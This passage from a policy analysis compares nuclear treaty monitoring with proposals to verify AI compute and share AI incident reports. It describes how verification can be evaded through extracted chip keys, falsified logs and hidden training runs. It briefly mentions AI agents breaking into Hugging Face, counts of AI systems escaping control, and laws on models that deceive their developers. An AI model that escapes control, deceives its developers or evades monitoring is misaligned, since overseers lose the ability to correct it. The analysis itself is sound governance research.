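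There is good evidence that such help brings states into agreements. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers began to require that recipients join nonproliferation agreements. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) examines how individual governments decided whether to join and finds that offering nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade them. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined the NPT partly to obtain Western technology. Case studies like these can show what influenced the decision-makers, but they provide less evidence about states that the same offer failed to persuade. The offer's influence also depends on suppliers acting together. Egypt now buys its nuclear technology from Russia and China, and it has not accepted the IAEA's most thorough inspections.

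Jeffrey Kaplow, another political scientist, argues in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) that states join when the treaty looks effective, with many members, strong inspections and real enforcement, because a government is reluctant to give up the bomb unless it expects others to do the same. He draws on membership data and the decisions of Australia and Switzerland. In the participation condition, this motive belongs to v, the assurance a state gains, and not to b, the civilian benefit. Gibbons also proposed a political explanation in a talk at Harvard's Belfer Center, arguing that states closer to American leadership are readier to accept further nonproliferation agreements. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the literature into five camps, which emphasise national security, international pressure, norms,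 benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. Herzog concludes that researchers have not yet settled which of these matter most.

Some states seem to receive more aid after they accept more monitoring. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered an Additional Protocol that gives its inspectors wider access, including to look for undeclared activities. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* compares 157 IAEA members between 2004 and 2012. Among countries whose UN votes differed most from those of the United States, joining the protocol went with a rise of about 10 percentage points in the chance of receiving aid. For a country like Cuba, it went with 27 percent more aid (margin of error 1 to 60 percent). The United Arab Emirates received less than $100,000 a year on average before it signed in 2009, $455,700 that year, and between about $400,000 and $700,000 a year afterwards. Countries friendly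 to the United States saw no such gain.

This may not be payment for concessions, although it looks like it. The data do not include which countries applied or which the IAEA turned down. The Emirates was also starting a nuclear power programme, which gave it other reasons to sign the protocol and to ask for help. The help averaged about $400,000 per country per year, including the countries that received nothing. That seems too little to change a government's mind about a military secret.

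A reward can keep a state in an agreement only if other states are willing to take the reward away, and the IAEA's members have been reluctant to do so. In 2006 the agency refused Iran safety-related help for a research reactor. But the US Congress's audit office (GAO 2009) found that neither the United States nor the IAEA systematically limited aid to countries that raised concerns about terrorism or proliferation. Several governments have proposed that any state leaving the NPT should lose its nuclear supplies. According to Ford, the only result has been a non-binding Security Council resolution in 2009 that encourages suppliers to demand their materials back.

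North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, in 2003. The United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union were then paying for two power reactors there under a 1994 deal. They had already stopped delivering fuel oil to North Korea after Washington accused it of secretly enriching uranium. The reactor project did not keep North Korea in the treaty, but the benefit was already in doubt, and a single case cannot show whether a more reliable benefit would have worked.

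### When the reward helps the cheat

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined IAEA projects since 1972 and found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes producing and processing nuclear fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They argue that this is because such help makes a weapons programme cheaper. The finding does not apply to help with cancer clinics or pest control. In Getmansky's data, where each case is one country in one year, only about 13 percent of cases include fuel-cycle help.

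Other studies of civilian nuclear help reached similar conclusions. *Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 article by Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats.

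Ambitious, technically capable states are more likely both to receive help and to want weapons, so a link between the two may not mean that help leads to proliferation. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler's *Replication data for: Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation* reexamined a related study by Matthew Kroenig, which had linked nuclear assistance to acquiring a bomb. The link disappeared when they used fuller measures of what each state could do on its own. This does not directly refute Brown and Kaplow, who studied a different kind of help, but the same problem could affect their study too. A state that already hopes to build weapons may ask for fuel-cycle projects for that reason.

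Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that civilian nuclear help can seriously hamper the growth of a developing country's weapons capacity. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. Such programmes attract monitoring that can reveal secret work. They also give a state more to lose from sanctions, which may cripple its energy programme, according to a Belfer Center brief on the article.

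Miller's argument comes closest to the participation condition because it concerns a benefit that a state would lose. But the state would lose it through sanctions, which other governments must be willing to impose. Compliance may also depend on how well others behave. Using data on violations of nonproliferation rules, Kaplow (2014) found strong support for the idea that a regime's track record affects whether members comply later, because they expect others to return their restraint. A network with a civilian use could still lose its members' cooperation if they saw a rival cheat without consequences.

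### Private gains from a public good

A public good, such as a worldwide warning system, benefits states whether or not they helped pay for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. In the economic theory of joint products, which Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler developed in the 1980s, a state might pay anyway because its contribution also produces something for that state alone.

Suppose that ten states can each build a monitoring station at a cost of 1, and that every station is worth 0.2 to each of the ten. A station is then worth 2 in total, twice its cost, but the state that builds it gets back only 0.2, so nobody builds. Now suppose that a station also gives its host trained engineers and better earthquake maps worth 0.9. The host gets back 1.1, and it builds. In general a state contributes when

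g + h > c

where g is its own share of the public benefit, h is its private gain, and c is the cost. If the station reveals secrets, the exposure e has to be added to c.

The best-known tests of the theory concern military alliances. In 1966 Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found that the larger members of NATO spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones, as expected if defence is a pure public good, because small allies can rely on the protection that large ones provide. Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that this pattern had weakened after the mid-1960s, as NATO came to rely more on conventional forces. These mainly protect the places where they are stationed, so each member kept more of the benefit of its own spending. The result fits the theory, but defence budgets also depend on domestic politics. Because NATO's members are allies, the tests provide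 little evidence about contributions that expose a state to a rival.

The CTBTO, which runs the test ban monitoring network, advertises "specific additional benefits" for states that host its stations. These benefits give a state a reason to build a station, but a host that stops sending data keeps its instruments, trained staff and recordings, so the benefits give it little reason to keep sharing.

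### Which kinds of monitoring have side benefits

Monitoring has civilian side benefits only if it produces something civilians can use. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched the trucks leave, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections gave both governments assurance about banned missiles, but the results were of little use to anyone else.

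In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) looked for patterns in treaty compliance mechanisms, using the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University, which contains 99 mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015.

| Finding | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanisms using an institution's inspectors | 4.9% | 47.4% |
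| Clauses forbidding interference with national technical means | 10 | 0 |
| Bans on concealment | 7 | 0 |

In 95 percent of cases under bilateral treaties, the inspectors came from the two parties themselves. Inspectors from institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and sensors, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. The reason is largely practical, since a hundred states cannot arrange to visit each other as easily as two can.

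Remote instruments are also the most likely source of side benefits, because they run all the time. A seismometer will also catch earthquakes, whereas an inspector who visits a missile base twice a year produces nothing a tsunami centre could use. The sample is small. The 4.9 percent figure represents at most four mechanisms, and several mechanisms often come from the same treaty. The researchers did the work in a two-day event, as part of an argument for a new body to inspect AI. The comparison shows how states have arranged monitoring, but it doesn't measure whether civilian benefits kept them in agreements.

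### Other reasons for staying

States may have stayed in the test ban network for several reasons besides its civilian uses. One is the intelligence it provides, which would give the United States a reason to stay even if nobody had ever used the network for tsunami warnings. Intelligence is a weaker explanation for signatories that have never arranged to receive the data.

For those countries, a better explanation is that membership is a small burden. A signatory that hosts no stations gives away no secrets, and its share of the budget is usually small. If it left, other states would ask whether it planned to test a bomb. Concern for its reputation could therefore keep a state in even if it gained nothing else, and the formula leaves this out. Prestige may also help explain why Russia remained a signatory, as the United States is, after withdrawing its ratification in 2023.

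Personal ties among scientists, like those the Geneva expert group built up, probably matter too, because they make cooperation easier to run and to resume. But scientists seldom decide whether a station may transmit data.

Civilian benefits have not been enough to bring some states into the treaty, notably India, which did not sign even after the 2004 tsunami. The tsunami service also cannot explain why most signatories stay, since only 22 of the 188 have an agreement to use it.

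A sharper test would be whether station hosts that use the tsunami service interrupt their data less often than hosts that do not. Russia had joined the service before 2019, and its stations still stopped sending data. But those stations collected radioactive particles, which do not help predict tsunamis, so switching them off did not affect the tsunami warnings Russia receives.

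## 2023 to 2026: proposals to monitor AI computing power

No international network yet monitors AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Governments that want one can still decide which civilian services it should provide and whether a state that left would lose them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap on compute in November 2023, and other researchers have since described in more detail how governments might check each other's compliance with such limits.

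### Why the proposals start from chips

A company that trains an AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms can be copied onto a memory stick, but compute is tonnes of machinery that needs power and cooling. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that advanced developers cannot do without compute. By then, the amount they used for training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, so a monitoring system would need the consent of only a few firms and governments. Suppliers can also refuse to sell chips. For the participation condition, this makes access to compute a benefit that a state could lose by leaving, unlike a tsunami warning.

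Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while a model learns. Regulators in the United States and the European Union were already using compute thresholds when Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a compute threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company governance.

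A rough calculation shows why a high threshold is convenient for monitors. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of AI compute, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Suppose that it manages half of that in practice, and that it uses 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. In a 90-day training run, each chip then contributes

0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹ operations

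| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ operations | 26,000 | 36 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,600 | 3.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 260 | 0.36 megawatts |

A state would struggle to hide a new site that draws 36 megawatts. But 0.36 megawatts is about what a large supermarket uses.

### Smaller training runs

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had trained most of the models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these included some models that had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that some had taken far fewer operations and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to a Chinese-language report by 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*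 (2026). He added that a rule based on 10²⁶ operations alone had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by AI agents at a platform for sharing models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and expects this to affect itself more than most competitors.

A threshold of 10²⁵ would not hold for long either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, so a developer could reach a given level of ability with a sixth of the operations a year later. At that rate the number needed falls tenfold in

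ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

A training threshold set at 10²⁵ operations in June 2026 would have to fall to 10²⁴ by about autumn 2027 to cover equally capable models.

Progress may have sped up since then. OpenAI has published figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed body of its own code. The error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluator METR. Both better algorithms and larger training runs can reduce this error, so the figures alone do not show that training needs are falling faster.

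*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the online forum LessWrong, described Anthropic's announcement as very bad news for compute verification. One plan for slowing AI had assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithms because monitors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair point about the present, but by the arithmetic above it delays the problem by only a year or two.

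Some proposals already set much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects powerful AI built with present methods to kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored site. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored owner could easily break the monitoring rule but could break the ban only very slowly.

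Such limits would be highly restrictive and intrusive to enforce. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the draft's own figures, so a developer could not repeat its training under the treaty. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, so inspectors would have to visit universities and hospitals as well as the giant sites, and lowering the threshold would expose more places to inspection. Better algorithms could still make models below the limit more dangerous, so the treaty would also restrict some research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

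Monitors could instead watch how a developer uses all of its compute. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and companies are quickly building more. According to *AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Daley points out that models can also gain abilities from extra compute while answering questions, which a measure of total compute would include but a limit on training would miss.

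### What each method would show a rival

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, surveyed what governments could verify. It made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Its findings differ by type of agreement.

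| Agreement | Verifiable now | After five years of serious work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
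| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that gives away knowledge or chips must accept some risk of misuse. Most hazard monitoring would fall into the two groups that governments cannot verify today.

A chip registry would list who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, considers following chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and several small sites can act as one large one. For older chips, the 2025 draft treaty relies on sales records, electricity use, police work and intelligence. A rival with access to a complete registry would know how much computing power a state has and could use the addresses to choose targets.

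Inspectors could start work almost immediately. They would count the chips in a data centre, check them for tampering and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. They would also see how the chips are connected, how the site is secured and perhaps which customers it serves. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, to limit what inspectors see by accident. Recruiting inspectors may be harder than giving them access. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

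Monitoring by satellite and power records needs less consent. In autumn 2026 an analyst at Epoch AI (*Our latest work*) estimated from outside that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such estimates give a rival nothing that the state could have withheld. Detailed power readings from inside a data centre are more sensitive, because minute-to-minute changes may show when an operator starts and stops a large job. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reliably distinguish training from other work if a state tried to disguise the training. Inspectors would do better if the operator first let them observe known jobs and record how each looks from outside.

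A chip could also report its own location. Several servers in known places send it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The main weakness is that a thief who extracts the key can answer from a computer near the server while the chip itself is elsewhere. Because this method reveals only a rough location, it is the least intrusive form of registry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated optional software of this kind.

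Records of computing work reveal the most. In outline, Scher and Thiergart's version runs as follows.

1. The operator logs every job, including how many chips it used and for how long.
2. Inspectors work out from the number of chips how many chip-hours were available.
3. They choose some of the logged jobs and run parts of them again in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that the logs are true.
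4. They subtract the verified jobs from the total. If the remaining chip-hours are too few for a banned training run, the operator has shown that it did not carry one out.

The trusted data centre would hold a rival's code and perhaps its models, and both governments would have to be sure nothing leaked. Even summary records are useful to an intelligence service. Daley notes that a series of these records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that analysts with better AI may later extract more from stored data than anyone expects today.

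A cruder method reveals almost nothing about the chips' work. Engineers could connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe attaching a second processor to each chip, in a tamper-proof case, to check the chip's work without showing it to anyone. They expect that engineers could design and test one version of this processor in under two years.

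Few of these ideas have been tested. Nvidia already sells chips that can run agreed code on one party's model and another party's test questions without revealing either side's secrets to the other, but Scher and Thiergart and the UN board doubt that this feature would withstand attack by a determined state. Daley mentions an experiment that measured and reduced information leaks from six narrow verification tasks, which is much easier than protecting a whole data centre. The UN board reports that expert estimates for building verification into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

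In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate how accurately logging within companies could verify that AI companies have slowed down, for example by cutting research on new abilities from 66 to 20 percent of their compute. They concede that basic logs are too easy to falsify for this, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. This estimate comes from analysis of possible attacks, not measurement. If it means 6 percent of a company's compute, the error would be small enough to check such a cut, but would make it hard to find one hidden training run. A company with a million H100s could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and 6 percent of that is 2.3 × 10²⁶, enough for two large runs.

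Some disclosure has begun without a treaty. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute and promised to give outside evaluators access to internal systems to verify such numbers. Anthropic chose what to publish, which makes this kind of disclosure easier than answering a rival government's questions.

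### How far the comparison with nuclear monitoring goes

Andersson Sundén and colleagues drew on a dataset of past treaties to propose a "Global AI Monitoring Network" modelled partly on the International Monitoring System (IMS). It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and any site when something looked wrong or a member asked. An unexplained jump in computing would trigger an inspection automatically. They want the trigger to be automatic because states rarely demand special inspections of a country with a powerful protector. The test ban treaty, by contrast, requires its council to vote on each inspection.

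A network for monitoring AI computing power would, like the seismic network that detects nuclear tests, run continuously and look for events too large to hide completely. Waves from an underground explosion reach stations in other countries without the tester's cooperation, and their shape helps to show what caused them. A data centre's power use and waste heat are also visible from outside, but they look the same whether the chips are designing medicines or planning cyberattacks.

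Seismologists also have to separate bombs from a background of earthquakes, but few governments mind if a rival studies their earthquakes. In a data centre, the background is commercial products, research and perhaps military work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were working worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. A network would have to pick out a dangerous run from activity that is mostly harmless and mostly confidential, and doing so would itself reveal secrets.

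The IMS became trustworthy by giving every signatory the raw recordings, but no AI company or army would accept that for its computing logs. Daley instead proposes what he calls filterability, in which the system would separate the evidence of compliance from all other data and let the inspected side check exactly what the inspectors had collected and kept. Cryptographers can do this for narrow questions, but nobody knows whether it would work across a whole country's data centres against a hostile state.

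AI training also has no equivalent of the radioactive gas that proves an explosion was nuclear. A training run leaves behind a file, which its owner can copy and move within hours. Daley cautions that a system that detects a run only after it has finished provides information but no warning. The same 10²⁶ operations also produce a more capable model each year, whereas a kiloton is always the same amount of explosive energy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their rules continuously, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997.

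One technique that does carry over comes from Norwegian seismologists, who calculate the largest explosion that could have gone unnoticed at a given place and time. Monitors could make a similar estimate for computing power by multiplying the number of chips they cannot account for by how much computation each could do. If they lost track of 1 percent of the world's 16 million AI chips, the missing 160,000 could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, provided that somebody could connect them. Unlike seismologists, the monitors must first know how many chips exist. That was a reasonable hope while one company manufactured almost all of them, but China now makes its own.

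Daley sees one useful model in the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested equipment for twenty years before diplomats negotiated the test ban treaty. He proposes that AI companies, chip makers and government scientists run similar trials, perhaps unofficially at first, but in short cycles because AI is developing too quickly for twenty years of testing.

### Four candidate civilian benefits

The instruments that the test ban network uses to detect nuclear explosions also record earthquakes, which gave the network a civilian use. Compute monitoring has no such by-product, so its designers would have to look for services that chip data could provide.

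Pooling data on chip faults is the closest parallel to the seismic case. Large clusters break down often. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. Operators could learn about rare faults sooner if they shared their records. A defect that strikes one chip in 10,000 each year would appear once or twice a year in a cluster of that size, but about 100 times a year among a million chips.

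Companies with small clusters would gain the most, since chip makers and the largest cloud companies already see huge numbers of failures. The states that matter most to an AI agreement would therefore gain least, as with seismic data. The gain would also shrink as Chinese operators switched to Huawei's chips, because data on Huawei faults is of little use to owners of Nvidia chips. The benefit is fairly excludable, since a network could stop sending new reports to a state that left, though that state would keep what it had learned.

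Reporting faults would also expose members. Daley lists outage patterns among the things that could show a rival how reliable a country's computing base is, and a saboteur would want to know which parts fail. Members could report faults by type of chip, without place or date, much as the Soviet bloc once shared a few numbers for each tremor and withheld the waveforms. Such limited reports would provide no assurance about anybody's training runs, but they might accustom engineers from rival states to working together.

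Tracing stolen chips looks more promising at first, because high-end chips are small, expensive and easy to resell. Interpol's members already share records of stolen cars. A similar list of stolen chips could help owners, insurers and honest buyers, and its managers could refuse searches from a state that left. A list of only the chips that owners had reported missing would expose very little.

Governments disagree about which chips count as stolen. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China in breach of US export rules. Washington considers those chips contraband, but a Chinese buyer would see them as a purchase that the United States had no right to prevent. A shared list could work for burglary and cargo theft, which both governments punish, but they would not agree to include diverted chips. A list of stolen chips would also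 cover too few chips to help much with monitoring training. Listing every chip would solve that problem, but it would expose as much information as a full registry.

The third candidate, better planning of power grids, would help a great many people, but of the four it gives states the least reason to take part. Data centres can add the demand of a small city within a year or two, and grid companies need to know when. A grid company needs that information from its own customers, which governments can require by domestic law, and it gains nothing from knowing the plans of data centres on another continent. Neighbours with connected grids, as in Europe, have some reason to share forecasts, but the United States and China have no common grid, so neither would lose any of this benefit by leaving an international network. Detailed load data would also show a rival which substations to attack.

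Access to shared compute is, in theory, the strongest candidate for a benefit to offer members. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to states that join their treaty, and Harack and colleagues rate pooled resources as verifiable today. States that cannot buy many advanced chips would gain a lot. If members used a shared data centre remotely, its managers could cut off a state the day it left. The same machines would provide both the benefit and the monitoring, because a data centre has to keep records of its users' jobs anyway.

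How members delivered the benefit would matter. A state that had received chips could keep using them after leaving until they wore out, which takes a few years. Factories would pose a greater risk. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats permission to make and own chips as a reward for joining, but warns that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. It therefore recommends stricter limits on manufacturing equipment than on chips. Brown and Kaplow found a similar danger in nuclear aid, where help with the fuel cycle was associated with more interest in weapons.

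Members could also use the shared compute itself to cheat. A pool of 100,000 H100s would be only 0.6 percent of the world total, but on the assumptions used above it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. To prevent this, managers would have to check what members were running, which would expose members' research to the managers. The UN board suggests neutral data centres that rivals build and guard together, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

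A larger weakness is that shared compute would offer the least to the United States and China, the two states that could determine whether a monitoring system succeeds. Each has far more compute of its own than any likely pool would contain. China would value access to the best American chips, but the United States is trying hard to deny it that access. Shared compute could still attract dozens of smaller states, which would be useful because a developer might otherwise move its training to a country outside the system.

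### Export controls and the dispute over tracking chips

In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips. It already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, requires exporters to get a licence to send such chips to any data centre that will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting requirements.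 The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule is a kind of compute monitoring, because it requires overseas data centres to identify their customers. But only the US government receives the results, and it uses them to keep chips from China. China could reasonably expect a shared registry to serve the same purpose. Every smuggled chip it declared would be evidence against the supplier, and Washington could use accurate data on China's shortages to see which controls were working.

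Beijing has objected to tracking features before. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers called for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. In November 2026 senators were still considering bills that included a proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Few forms of monitoring would be less acceptable to China than a location check that an American company designs at the American government's request to enforce American export law.

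Supporters of monitoring reply that the checks do not have to be inside the chip. The UN board describes power meters and communication monitors that engineers could attach to existing chips and that would detect tampering. It also wants several countries to audit hardware and software for backdoors. Governments could jointly design such devices and take random samples apart. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each brought its own instruments to the other's nuclear test. The United States would need the same assurance about Huawei's chips, which no foreign company makes and no American supplier can track.

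The United States might also trade its export controls for monitoring. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let members buy chips that it denies to outsiders, on condition that monitors watch the chips. For China, access to chips could then outweigh considerable exposure, and b in the participation condition would be large for the one state that has little interest in the four civilian services. But Washington would have to give up a policy with wide support in Congress, and China would have to believe that no later president would restore it. Chinese officials have little reason to believe that now. The November rule came on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year during a fragile trade truce.

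Some supporters argue instead that controls help monitoring by keeping chips in fewer countries. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer governments then have to agree. This is true in the short run, but controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. The Horinger data centre is small by American standards, but it uses Huawei's chips, which a monitoring system based on TSMC's sales records would not count.

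American opposition to global rules may be the harder obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. Four months later the administration ordered US withdrawal from 66 international bodies. A country that expects to stay ahead also has less to gain from mutual warning. Scher and Thiergart concede that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and security preserve the American lead. Daley thinks monitoring becomes attractive only when neither side can be sure a lead would last.

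The opposition is mainly to global institutions, and a compute agreement could begin without one. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend that governments first oversee their own AI companies under bilateral arrangements, while preparing a multilateral body for later. Scher and Thiergart say that most of their methods would also work for domestic regulation, so the United States could develop them for its own companies without accepting foreign inspectors. The United States has also stayed in the test ban organization, whose monitoring gives it intelligence that it cannot get alone. A compute network would have to offer it comparable intelligence about Chinese data centres, and China would regard sharing that information as exposure.

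## 2024 to 2026: sharing reports of AI incidents

A network that monitored AI compute would need access to a rival's chips and records. Sharing reports of AI incidents would require much less access, because a government can tell a rival about an incident without admitting inspectors or revealing how many chips it has. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes harm or nearly does. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting such incidents to each other.

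The weakness of sharing incident reports is that it depends on the sender's willingness to report. Instruments in other countries can pick up an underground explosion whether or not the state responsible wants them to. When an AI system goes wrong inside a laboratory, the laboratory normally knows first and has the most to lose from telling anyone.

### Databases and reporting laws

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China, runs a public AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles from many countries and groups those about the same event. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system contributed to actual harm, and a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed. In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, which governments can choose whether to use. It is a form with 29 items, seven of them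 compulsory, designed to let regulators compare reports from different countries.

These databases mostly contain incidents that somebody has already made public. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, quotes two different counts. Stanford's AI Index listed 362 incidents in 2025, 55 percent more than the year before. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August 2026, including 306 in July alone. The two groups count different things, and a rise in either total may partly reflect more people looking for incidents. Seismologists can estimate that their network detects every earthquake above magnitude 4.0 in a given region, but nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for AI incidents.

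Several governments now require companies to report incidents that might never reach the news.

| Place | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | A network security incident above a set size, such as a leak of data on a million people or direct losses of 5 million yuan | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial internet regulator |
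| European Union | Serious harm linked to one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California | Death or injury after the theft or loss of control of a model, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
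| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

China's rules, in force since November 2025, cover network security in general and require reports based on the size of the damage. They would cover an AI agent that stole the records of a million people, but not a model that deceived its developers without doing damage. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, deception can be reportable even if nobody is harmed, but the theft of a model is reportable only if people are harmed. The same event could therefore require a report within hours in China and none in California, or the reverse, so negotiators could not simply borrow a notification threshold from existing law.

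California also limits the duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less, so the law probably already misses models it was meant to cover. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply.

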